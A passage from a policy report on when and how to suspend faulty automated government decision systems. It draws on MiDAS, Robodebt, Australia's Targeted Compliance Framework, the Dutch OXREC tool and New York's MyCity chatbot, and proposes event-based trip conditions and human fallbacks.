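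Audits needed to check the evidence of intent as well as whether an overpayment had occurred. A claimant who was overpaid $1,000 through an honest mistake owed $1,000, but a fraud finding could add a penalty of up to $4,000. An audit that checked only for overpayments would have missed thousands of wrongful penalties.

The 44% also shows that investigators were only a partial safeguard. The comparison with the computer-only cases is rough, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. But staff working from the same averaged wages could easily repeat the program's mistake.

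### Rulings and warnings in Michigan

The earliest ruling in the Free Press investigation came on 29 April 2014, seven months after MiDAS started. A landscaping worker had truthfully reported quitting a job, but the system had accused him of fraud. Judge Winston Wheaton wrote that the finding "resulted from a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency's representative conceded at the hearing that the man had committed no fraud, so at least one staff member knew of a fault by then.

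Similar warnings followed. In May, the contractor CSG Government Solutions reported that documents supporting older cases were often no longer available. On 19 June, Judge Marten Garn threw out a fraud finding against a man who had not registered for work. The system had not detected this and had kept paying him, and the agency could not find one of its own decisions in the case. On 24 July, Judge Nancy Bondar blamed another wrong accusation on the system's inability to read information the agency had collected. CSG reported in September that the scanning software was not fully connected to MiDAS, but automatic decisions continued for another 11 months.

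The best-known appeal figures became public only with the Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), dated 5 February 2016, six months after the agency had stopped. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), judges had upheld the agency in 8% of fraud cases. They had reversed, modified, dismissed or sent back the other 92%, so the 92% is not a pure error rate. The auditors also found that the appeals queue had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency said it generally agreed with the findings and had already acted on most of the recommendations.

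Successful appeals set only a minimum for the error rate. In Michigan, people appealed only 4,955 of 67,739 fraud cases, or 7%. If judges upheld the fraud finding in 8% of those appeals, the minimum was just under 7% of all fraud cases, about a tenth of the error rate that the agency's review eventually found. The success rate among people who appealed was much closer to the review's figure, but no one could have relied on that in 2014.

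A small random check would have revealed the problem. With 85% of the computer's findings wrong, 20 files drawn at random would have contained about 17 errors. At 45 minutes a file, one caseworker could have reviewed them in two days. The review would have had to include the scanned documents and old records that MiDAS could not read. A high reversal rate is therefore most useful as a reason to order such a check immediately, and the result can then trigger the suspension.

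Michigan had financial reasons not to examine MiDAS closely. According to Carr, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Suspending MiDAS would have cut off income that the state was starting to rely on, though none of this proves that anyone kept it running for the money.

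### Robodebt's warnings before and after launch

In Australia, the first internal warnings came before the system existed. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. In 2014, a Social Services lawyer advised that debts calculated by averaging annual income might not be consistent with that law. That year, Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. The summary does not give the size of the differences, so the 95% figure does not measure harm, but it was ample reason to investigate how much harm averaging could cause.

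Human Services officials removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015. The final text included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A draft brief on the results of the 2015 pilot never went to the head of the department.

Staff who handled the cases also noticed the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told a supervisor, a help desk and two directors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the facts needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with these concerns.

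The online version of the scheme started in July 2016, and by December public criticism was loud. Human Services replied that about 80% of the letters it had sent since July had led to a debt. This figure did not measure accuracy, though critics called it a 20% error rate. The department counted a debt as a success even when averaging had created it, so a higher share of wrong debts would have looked like better performance.

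The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry on 10 January 2017 because of a high volume of complaints, according to the office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Louise Macleod, a former official of the office, describes the increase as dramatic in InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The office had already been talking to the department about people's experience of benefit debts in 2015–16, according to its *What we do*.

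The department then suspended part of the scheme. From February to August 2017, it stopped applying averaged income to people who had received a first letter but had not finished the review. During that time it improved the process and added a manual step before any averaged calculation, but it kept the averaging. The reset rule for the invented service requires a written account of the cause. Such a rule would have kept Robodebt suspended, because the cause was still there. Instead the scheme grew. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission cites 681,292 reviews in the programme that began in early 2017.

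About 48% of the people who received a first letter in that programme ended up with no debt. In later years, officials used averaging in 52–66% of the debts they calculated. If those shares applied throughout and each review concerned one person, the programme produced roughly 180,000 to 230,000 averaged debts after the complaints had prompted an official inquiry.

### How the Ombudsman's report became a defence

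The Ombudsman's inquiry could have ended Robodebt in 2017, but its published report helped the scheme continue. The Royal Commission found that Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman. When they later sent it, they attached newer advice that contradicted it and falsely explained that Human Services had since changed the process. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reported Macleod's evidence about this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

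The head of Social Services also signed a letter stating that the scheme met legislative requirements, without knowing about the 2014 advice or asking whether any legal advice existed. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and published it with the inquiry report in April 2017. The report criticised the scheme's planning and communication but did not rule on its legality. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's view that the inquiry "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's supporters "a shield against criticism". Both departments cited the report for years. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission's 2026 report says the Ombudsman had found the system consistent with the law.

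In 2019, the Ombudsman drafted a passage on legality for a follow-up report. The new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, argued that it could prejudice a court case and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the passage. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised that the claimant in that case had good prospects of winning.

A watchdog's conclusion is therefore a poor trip condition if the watchdog depends on the agency for its evidence. The date the watchdog opens an investigation is a better one, because the agency cannot negotiate over it.

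### What the department did with the tribunal's rulings

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which set aside a number of decisions based on averaging in 2016 and 2017. The most important ruling came on 8 March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged annual income could not prove a debt and directed the department to recalculate from fortnightly pay records.

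Human Services did not appeal the ruling. One of its lawyers had examined it and found no legal error. The department carried out such rulings in the individual cases, as far as was convenient, and kept averaging for everyone else, saying that other tribunal members had decided differently. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the cases public. First-level rulings stayed unpublished, so other claimants could not use them, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them.

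In 2018, Social Services dropped an appeal against another such ruling. An internal note had pointed out that the appeal would make the question of illegality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the scheme's online phase. In August that year, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid for the advice, but nobody asked the firm to finalise it or showed it to the minister.

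Two claimants brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019, which forced the department to get a definitive opinion. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, delivered it on 24 September. The minister for Human Services, by then renamed Services Australia, did not learn of the opinion for another five weeks. On 19 November, the minister announced that officials would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and the scheme closed completely in June 2020.

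### Which rules would have fired, and when

The two histories look like this on one timeline.

| | Michigan | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 October 2013 | 1 July 2015 |
| First known evidence inside the agency | 29 April 2014 | 2014, before launch |
| First signal visible outside it | 29 April 2014, a judge's ruling | December 2016, public complaints |
| Halt | 7 August 2015 | 19 November 2019 |
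| Time from visible signal to halt | 15 months | Almost three years |
| Cases in between | About 27,700 computer-only fraud decisions | Most of the 681,292 later reviews |

The Michigan case count assumes that the computer decided cases at an even pace. The table shows only the earliest evidence on record, and staff may have known sooner.

A trip condition would have needed a more definite trigger than a first warning. The rules below are hypothetical and written with hindsight, but each uses an event that officials could have specified before launch.

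| System | Rule | Date of the trip | Time before the actual halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Three rulings within 90 days trace a fraud finding to missing or unread records | 24 July 2014 | 12 months |
| Robodebt | More than 10% of test debts differ from those that staff calculate by hand | 2014 | Would have prevented the launch |
| Robodebt | The Ombudsman opens an investigation because of complaints | 10 January 2017 | 34 months |
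| Robodebt | A tribunal rejects the method itself, and the department does not appeal within 28 days | 5 April 2017 | 31 months |

If MiDAS made its computer-only decisions at an even pace, about 22,600 of them came after 24 July 2014. With 85% of them wrong, automatic suspension on that date would have spared people about 19,000 false findings. Without monthly counts of rulings, it is harder to tell when a rule based on the reversal rate would have suspended the system. Such a rule would also have responded more slowly as the queue for hearings grew.

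The pre-launch test is the best of the Australian rules because it would have protected everyone and needed only a comparison the department had already made. After launch, a random audit could have served the same purpose if auditors had obtained payslips instead of relying on the tax office's annual figure.

The rule based on unappealed rulings is the strongest of the rules for a live system. It does not depend on a noisy count, and the department can avoid the suspension by appealing, which puts the question before a higher authority. But it cannot accept that a method is unlawful in one case and keep using it in thousands of others. An agency could still avoid the rule by conceding a case before a ruling. Human Services recalculated one claimant's debt within days of the start of the 2019 court case and tried to avoid a judgment on averaging. The rule should therefore also count cases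 that the agency concedes.

Tying a trip to the Ombudsman's investigation is riskier. Investigations begin for many reasons, and an Ombudsman might hesitate to open one if it would stop a national programme.

### Whether anyone would have had to obey

Nobody in either case had a duty to stop the system when signs of a problem appeared. Michigan's judges and the Australian tribunal ruled on individual appeals, and Australia's Ombudsman could only recommend changes. Michigan's agency had the power to end automatic decisions, and eventually did, but no rule specified when it should.

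Robodebt's officials felt bound to keep the scheme running. Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services in 2017, believed that Cabinet's decision required it to go ahead, and the budget included A$4.8 billion in expected savings from it. A suspension threshold in the department's own manual would have carried little weight against those commitments. To be binding, the threshold would have had to be in the law or in Cabinet's approval, with budget figures that allowed for a suspension. The scheme eventually saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

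Public servants also had personal reasons to keep bad news to themselves. The Royal Commission describes intense pressure to deliver savings, and lawyers who adapted their advice to what senior officials wanted to hear. Officials treated each warning as a separate problem. The department knew of suicides among people with alleged debts and examined individual cases, but the deaths did not lead it to review how it raised debts.

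The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments identify significant tribunal rulings and report them to senior officials, that the tribunal's successor publish them, and that public servants have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* describes a bill that would create the duty to assist, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the measures on responses to the Ombudsman are now in place. These reforms make warnings harder to hide, but reporting a ruling to a senior official does not itself suspend the system. In 2017 the chief lawyer of Human Services received a summary of the March ruling within about ten weeks and did nothing to stop the scheme.

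### Whether the warnings stand out only in hindsight

The right three rulings are easier to pick out a decade later than they were at the time, because large benefit programmes lose appeals and receive complaints every week. Michigan's judges upheld the agency in only 21% of its non-fraud cases, so losing on appeal was not unusual there. Officials also saw reassuring evidence. CSG's reports mostly praised MiDAS for its efficiency, and some Australian tribunal members accepted averaged debts.

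For Robodebt, the records largely answer this objection, because they show officials reacting to the warnings at the time. In January 2017, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop work on it, out of concern that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. Later that year, when the consultants PwC had almost finished a critical report, Campbell decided that the department should not receive it. Both decisions suggest that Campbell had noticed the warnings.

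The objection has more force in Michigan. The 2014 rulings are ones that journalists found and chose to publish, and the number of rulings that upheld the computer in the same months is unknown. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, said that "the drumbeat was loud in April of 2014", but one ruling in April is weak evidence for switching off a new system. By September, several judges and the agency's own contractor had described the same kind of fault, so from then on the agency had good reason at least to recheck a sample.

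A rule fixed before launch also weakens the objection, because officials only have to count the events they named in it, rather than recognise the important warning among hundreds.

### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries such as the Robodebt Royal Commission examine disasters, not systems that were correctly suspended after a week or ran for ten years without trouble. Case reports can therefore show that a signal was present before a failure, but not how often the same signal appears when nothing is wrong.

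Suppose 100 agencies run similar systems and five are faulty. A rule based on lost appeals trips in all five and in 19 of the 95 sound ones. Then 19 of its 24 trips, or 79%, would be false, but inquiries into the five failures would find only that the rule worked every time.

The evidence within an inquiry is selective too. The Royal Commission warned that the experiences of the staff who came forward might not be typical of their colleagues' experiences. Because it could demand documents, the Commission is a good source on what officials knew and did, but it had no reason to collect appeal rates from programmes that worked.

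Agencies could collect those themselves. For comparison, judges in Michigan reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016, after staff had taken over the fraud decisions. If that was an ordinary year, a threshold of 40% would have suspended an acceptable process. The 41% is not fully comparable with the auditors' 92%, which also included dismissals and cases sent back. An agency that wants to use reversals in a trip condition should count them in the same way for several years, across all its programmes, before choosing a threshold.

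## Faults that internal checks did not show: Australia, the Netherlands and New York

The officials behind MiDAS and Robodebt had seen judges and tribunals overturn their systems' results. In the three cases below, the organisation's own checks did not reveal the main fault. The outsiders who found it were lawyers working on another question, a justice inspectorate and two newsrooms. The Australian system was a rule-based program, the Dutch one a statistical formula fitted to old records, and the New York one an AI chatbot.

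### A change from "must" to "may"

Since July 2018, Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise people on benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. After repeated failures, a person enters a "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. The third cancels the payment, and the person gets nothing for four weeks and has to reapply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy. Services Australia, which had a different name when it ran Robodebt, handles the penalties.

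Until 2022, the law required the agency to impose these penalties on anyone without a reasonable excuse. If an officer rejected the excuse and recorded the failure, the program cancelled the payment automatically. On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed the wording from "must" to "may". Officers who rejected an excuse then also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be, for instance, if someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

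Neither agency changed the program or told officers to consider this. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people had their payments cancelled in this unlawful way before the department stopped the practice on 4 July 2024. No officer considered their circumstances, though some of them might have lost their payments even if one had.

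Services Australia nearly found the problem before the law passed. In April 2021, it asked the department what removing "must" would mean and called a meeting about this "critically important". The department answered that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Inside the department, the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers, who had never designed the new wording to support automated decisions, assumed that the policy team understood it.

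### Why the quality checks missed it

The department tested each software release against its business rules, the written instructions for what the program should do. The rules had not changed, so the program passed. Services Australia had staff who looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but they believed the legislation supported automatic cancellation. Another team there investigated serious harm to individuals, but automatic cancellations would have looked like normal practice to that team.

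A random audit like the invented service's would probably have missed the fault too. Caseworkers following the official guidance would have asked only whether the person had a reasonable excuse and marked the cancellation correct. Every check relied on the same mistaken belief about the law, so this was what safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

The internal checks did catch another kind of mistake. In February 2024, the department's regular checks found that repairs to two earlier software errors had created a third, which had imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. In that case the program did not follow its own rules, whereas the unlawful cancellations exactly followed rules that were out of date.

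Testing the program with the missed morning appointment, an example in the bill's explanatory memorandum, would have exposed the fault. A tester could have entered that case, rejected the excuse and then tried to record a decision not to cancel the payment. The program would have cancelled it as soon as the tester recorded the failure.

### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the department on a separate issue warned it that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July, two months before the lawyers finalised the advice.

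If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly, at about 36 a month, about 350 people lost their payments after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted in September, but found that by March it knew enough to act without delay. While the department waited, the people who stood to lose their income bore the risk that it was wrong.

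The department did not announce the pause. In November 2024, it published a note saying that in July cancellations had appeared incorrect and that it had "immediately stopped" them. The note did not mention the warning ten months before the pause.

### Stopping one kind of decision at a time

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations lists five pauses, which took a year to complete.

| Date of the pause | Decisions that stopped |
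|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancelling payments for persistent failures |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancelling payments when someone did not reconnect with employment services within four weeks |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancelling payments when someone left a job voluntarily or lost it through misconduct |
| 6 March 2025 | Reducing payments for persistent failures |
| 5 July 2025 | Suspending or cancelling payments when someone refused work |

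The July 2024 pause was too narrow. The program went on cancelling payments under the four-week reconnection rule, and 45 more people wrongly received automated cancellations. In late September, the department also found that the program counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few to reconnect.

The reconnection rule also affected far more people than the rule behind the first pause, which had led to about 36 cancellations a month. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) puts the number of cancellations at more than 80,000 in a year. At that rate, there would have been about 18,000 between the July and September pauses. Most of these may have been lawful, but the department had not checked.

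Reductions for persistent failures are a clearer example of poor scope. The 2022 amendment gave officers the same discretion over reductions as over cancellations, yet the reductions continued for another eight months. When the department announced the March 2025 pauses, ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations, said the failures that led to them had affected more than 10,000 people.

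An agency that suspends one kind of decision should therefore also suspend any other kind that depends on the same law, code or instructions, until somebody has checked it. This rule would have stopped the reductions on the same day as the cancellations. It might not have stopped the reconnection cancellations, which came under a different section of the law, unless the agency had also treated the shared computer system as a reason to suspend them.

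The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework system for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations and concluded in June 2025 that it could not give assurance about the system's decisions. Deloitte later corrected some footnotes and references, according to the department's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. Most temporary payment suspensions continued despite Deloitte's conclusion. ACOSS said after the review came out that they still affected hundreds of thousands of people each quarter.

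### The restart in 2026

In December 2025, the Australian government promised money for compensation and for staff to make the decisions that the law does not let a program make. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) ruled out any restart until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful.

*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026), by the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, set out a restart in stages. If the tests succeeded, cancellations under the reconnection rule and payment suspensions for refusing work would resume first. Both resumed on 26 October 2026. The department expects the rest to follow in early 2027, including the cancellations it stopped first. It began inviting people to claim compensation in October.

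The order of the restart is sensible in one respect, because the department is holding back decisions that need an officer's discretion until it has the new staff. But the reconnection rule accounted for the most cancellations, and the department has not capped their number, whereas HMRC did when it resumed its child benefit checks. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had asked the government not to go ahead. Several of them belong to the department's advisory group for the framework and say the department has not answered their questions.

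Duggan decides whether the conditions for a restart are met, so the organisation that made the original mistake also makes the final decision. The 2022 amendment also required the department to issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal safeguards for automated services, but the framework is still a draft more than four years later.

### The Dutch formula with two groups swapped

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. From 2018, its staff used OXREC, a tool developed at Oxford University, in every advisory case. OXREC uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years, and rates the risk as low, medium or high. Staff compare the result with their own judgement and may depart from it if they give reasons.

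The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the program's code in 2025. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes three software errors, all present since 2018:

- The program used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round.
- It treated anyone imprisoned for less than six months as not imprisoned.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512, although the published formula has 0.571.

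The first two errors cancelled out for people with short prison terms. The program put them in the wrong group, then applied the wrong formula for that group, which happened to be the right one for them. If a programmer had corrected only the swap, these people would have got wrong results. The Australian repairs did create a new error, so somebody has to test the whole program again after each correction.

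How the service used the formula caused further errors. The formula's weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service applied it to suspects and to people who had never been in prison. Eleven of the 13 characteristics had different definitions in the two countries. The Dutch version also left out the question about severe mental illness, so it treated everyone as free of it.

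To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate ran simulations with all possible answers to the questions.

| Type of reoffending | Correct risk category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent offence | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

OXREC therefore gave the wrong category for general reoffending in about 21% of simulated cases. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds this up to about a quarter. The share among real people may differ, because some combinations of answers are more common than others. Nobody knows how many recommendations or sentences changed as a result. In its answers to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the government said that nobody can reconstruct the judgements staff would have made with correct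 scores.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The service had commissioned a test of OXREC on Dutch offenders before it relied on the tool. In that test, OXREC ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden. Its developers also lowered everyone's score to fit Dutch reoffending rates. But testing the published formula cannot reveal mistakes programmers make when copying it into another system.

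None of the three signals discussed earlier would have helped much. A change detector would have found nothing, because the errors were there from the first day. Staff seldom learn whether the people they assess reoffend, and a two-year prediction can't be fully checked until the two years have passed. Suspects could not complain about the swapped formula because they had no way of seeing it.

Staff were also a weak safeguard, because they had little reason to trust their own doubts about a result. The software did not show them which answers had raised a score, and an internal podcast told them that their judgement without OXREC was no better than tossing a coin.

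Checking two cases by hand would have revealed the swap. A tester could have used the published formula to calculate scores for one long-term prisoner and one person outside prison, and both would have differed from the program's scores.

### Seven months to pause OXREC

The inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause OXREC until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's report came out. The government said that staff needed new working arrangements first and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible. The inspectorate thought a temporary stop would be logical if the service could not repair the errors soon, but the service had told it that stopping would seriously disrupt its work.

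The pause covers only OXREC. The service still uses three other tools for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found no errors in their calculations, but no one has validated two of them on Dutch offenders. Keeping all three in use is defensible, since the swapped formulas were specific to OXREC, but there should be a deadline for validating those two. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) promises a full check of OXREC's software before it returns to use and a progress report to parliament in autumn 2026.

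The inspectorate classes OXREC as a high-risk AI system. The service did not consider it AI because the formula does not keep learning, and so took no steps to prepare for the EU's AI Act. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, use the case to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

### The New York chatbot that stayed online

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners learn about city rules. In 2024, reporters from the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it with ordinary questions. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that landlords could reject tenants with federal housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal, the last under a 2020 city law. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

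The city kept the chatbot running, and the mayor, Eric Adams, said that the city would fix the problems. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had once described how an Air Canada chatbot misled a customer and then said, "That can't happen to government." Officials warned users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal advice, corrected some of the answers and seem to have restricted the questions it would take.

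New York shut down the chatbot because of a budget gap. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the newsrooms' coverage and suggested the cut. By 4 February, 22 months after the newsrooms had shown the chatbot to be unreliable, the city had taken it down and was sending visitors to its ordinary website.

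Business owners could still have used that website if the city had suspended the chatbot in 2024. The city could also have blocked only the topics on which the chatbot recommended something illegal. Stopping the whole service over one wrong answer would be too strict, because any chatbot makes some mistakes. A better rule would be to ask a disputed question in ten different ways and block the topic if the chatbot recommends something illegal in three or more answers.

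### Trip conditions based on events

In all three cases, the organisation could have specified in advance an event that called for a new check. An event-based trip condition suspends a system when such an event happens, even if there is no sign of error, until someone has checked it again. This can catch faults that don't change the error rate, the incoming cases or the number of complaints.

| Event | Example | Check needed before the system may run |
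|---|---|---|
| A law that the program applies changes | "Must" becomes "may" in April 2022 | Test cases written from the new wording |
| The data or the people assessed change | OXREC moves from Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects | An audit of a sample of the new cases |
| Someone changes the code or the approved procedure | The Australian software repairs of 2023 | Test cases worked out by hand |
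| An outside expert warns in writing that decisions may be unlawful | The lawyers' warning of September 2023 | Firm advice that the decisions are lawful |

The third of these would also have covered HMRC's decision to move its employment check without a formal risk assessment.

One way to enforce such a rule is a certificate listing the law, data sources, code version and written procedure that somebody has checked together. The program runs only while all four still match the certificate. A computer can compare the code and the data format every night. A person must enter changes in the law, but the dates they take effect are public.

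The Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to test a system each time they modify it and to keep monitoring its decisions. In April 2022 the relevant law changed but nobody modified the Australian program, so a rule that covered only software changes would not have required a test.

Who checks the program matters just as much. If the department's policy team had checked the program in 2022, they would probably have approved it, because they believed the amendment changed nothing. The checker should be a lawyer or tester who did not work on the change and who starts from the text of the law, not from the department's summary.

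After a written warning, the agency could allow itself 28 days to obtain firm advice that the decisions are lawful, and suspend them if it doesn't get that advice. In Australia, this rule would have stopped the cancellations by the end of October 2023 and spared nearly 300 people. If the warning had been wrong, each extra month of suspension would have let about 36 people keep four weeks' support they would otherwise have lost, a total of roughly A$50,000–60,000 a month at 2025 rates.

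### Whether such rules would stop systems constantly

Laws, data and software change often, so an agency might fear that suspending its systems after every change would mean they hardly ever ran. Suppose the invented agency updates its model four times a year, faces two changes in benefit law, and twice finds that another department has altered its data without notice. If each event stopped the model for two weeks, it would be off for 16 weeks a year, which few agencies would accept.

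But the agency knows about six of these eight events beforehand and can finish the checks before the change takes effect. If it does, only the two unexpected changes in the data stop the model. If each takes three days to check, the model is off for six days a year. For planned changes, the rule works as a deadline, and the model stops only if the agency misses it. The Australian agencies had more than ten months between the bill's introduction and the day it became law.

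A software update need not suspend the system, because the old version can keep running while testers examine the new one. A change in the law may require suspension, because it may make the old version unlawful.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman gives dates for six changes to the framework's rules or software between the framework's launch and July 2024, about one a year. At least three of them led to a fault. The proportion for changes in general is certainly lower, because the list comes from an investigation into faults and leaves out routine updates that caused none.

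An agency can handle most routine updates automatically by running last month's cases through the old and new versions and letting the update go ahead if every person gets the same result. This check does not work after a change in the law, when results may be wrong because they stayed the same, as happened in Australia.

Officials could also avoid the rule by calling a change minor. The department did not expect its amendment to alter any process, so it would have exempted itself in good faith. The trigger should therefore be any amendment to a section of law that the program applies. The checker should then decide whether the amendment matters, which may take ten minutes for a renumbered paragraph.

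These rules cannot catch a fault that is present from the start unless the launch counts as an event. Two of the five software errors in the Australian framework dated from its first day, as did OXREC's swapped formulas. No system should start without a certificate, and the certificate should expire after a fixed period even if nothing has changed. With a two-year limit, OXREC would have needed new checks in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and a tester with the published formula could have found the swap at any of them.

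## Handing the work back to human staff

The hypothetical service will receive another 10,000 claims the week after its model is suspended, whether the cause is a failed audit or an expired certificate. The agency must decide beforehand who will handle those claims. It should also know whether those people make fewer mistakes than the model.

### Four fallbacks

The table lists four fallbacks, starting with the one that needs the least labour. It assumes that a caseworker takes 45 minutes to read a claim, as in the audits, and ten minutes to review the model's answer.

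| Fallback | What happens | Caseworkers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold adverse decisions | Benefits continue, and the model issues no new flags | None | Bad claims stay in payment |
| Return to an earlier version | The last version that passed its checks takes over | None beyond the four auditors | No help if the claimants or the law have changed |
| Review each output | A caseworker confirms or overturns every answer | 44 | Reviewers may follow a faulty model |
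| Decide from scratch | A caseworker reads every claim without the model | 200 | Few agencies have that many people to spare |

An agency could save labour by fully checking only the 500 flagged claims, which would take ten caseworkers. But they would never see the bad claims that the model had not flagged.

The invented service uses a hold, which is the right default for a system that makes or prompts adverse decisions. For a system that approves payments, the nearest equivalent is to pay new claims provisionally and check them later. Where the law does not allow that, staff have to decide the claims.

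### Why one week off can take seven weeks to clear

Suppose the invented agency could not pay a claim until somebody had screened it, and that during a suspension it could find 60 caseworkers, who together would handle 3,000 claims a week. After one week, the backlog would be 10,000 − 3,000 = 7,000 claims. Once the model was back, it would take the new claims, and most of the caseworkers would return to their usual jobs. If those who remained could clear 1,000 old claims a week, the backlog would last seven weeks.

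Each further week of suspension adds another seven, so the reset rule's two-week minimum would take 14 to clear.

These figures leave out calls from people who are waiting. In HMRC's child benefit checks, the number of calls each week equalled 17–19% of the number of enquiries more than a week old. If the same caseworkers answer the telephone and each call takes 15 minutes, three calls take as long as one claim. Calls to Canada's tax and benefit lines averaged 16 minutes, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

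| Weekly calls as a share of waiting claims | Weeks to clear after a one-week suspension | Weeks to clear after a two-week suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 14 |
| 10% | 8 | 19 |
| 18% | 9 | 31 |
| 30% | 12 | Never |

In the last case, answering the calls would take more time than the caseworkers have, so they would never reach the old claims.

*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models repeat calls to the call centres that handle food benefits in Missouri. Most callers who hang up call again, some within hours and some after several days, because they need help to buy food and have nowhere else to go. The standard staffing formula, Erlang-A, assumes they never call back, so it underestimates the number of staff needed.

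An overloaded human service can turn people away as arbitrarily as a faulty model does. Missouri had 200–300 staff for both calls and scheduled interviews, but estimated that it needed more than 400 for calls alone to answer 80% of them within two minutes. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of the state's refusals were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, and a court ruled that the system violated applicants' right to due process.

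Daw and colleagues find that an agency can reach the same waiting times with fewer extra staff if it also shortens calls or requires claim renewals less often. During a suspension, an agency could likewise postpone routine renewals to reduce the number of extra staff it needs. It could also run the repaired model on the held claims, which would take hours instead of weeks. At its usual rate, the model would flag about 350 of the 7,000 held claims, and a person should release those flags gradually.

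### How long real agencies took

HMRC recovered fairly quickly once its staff turned to the open enquiries at the end of October 2025. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC had completed 76% of eligible claimants' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. By the end of March, it had completed 99% of all cases. But much of the early progress came from the restored employment check, which released payments automatically. HMRC could not say how long families had waited on average.

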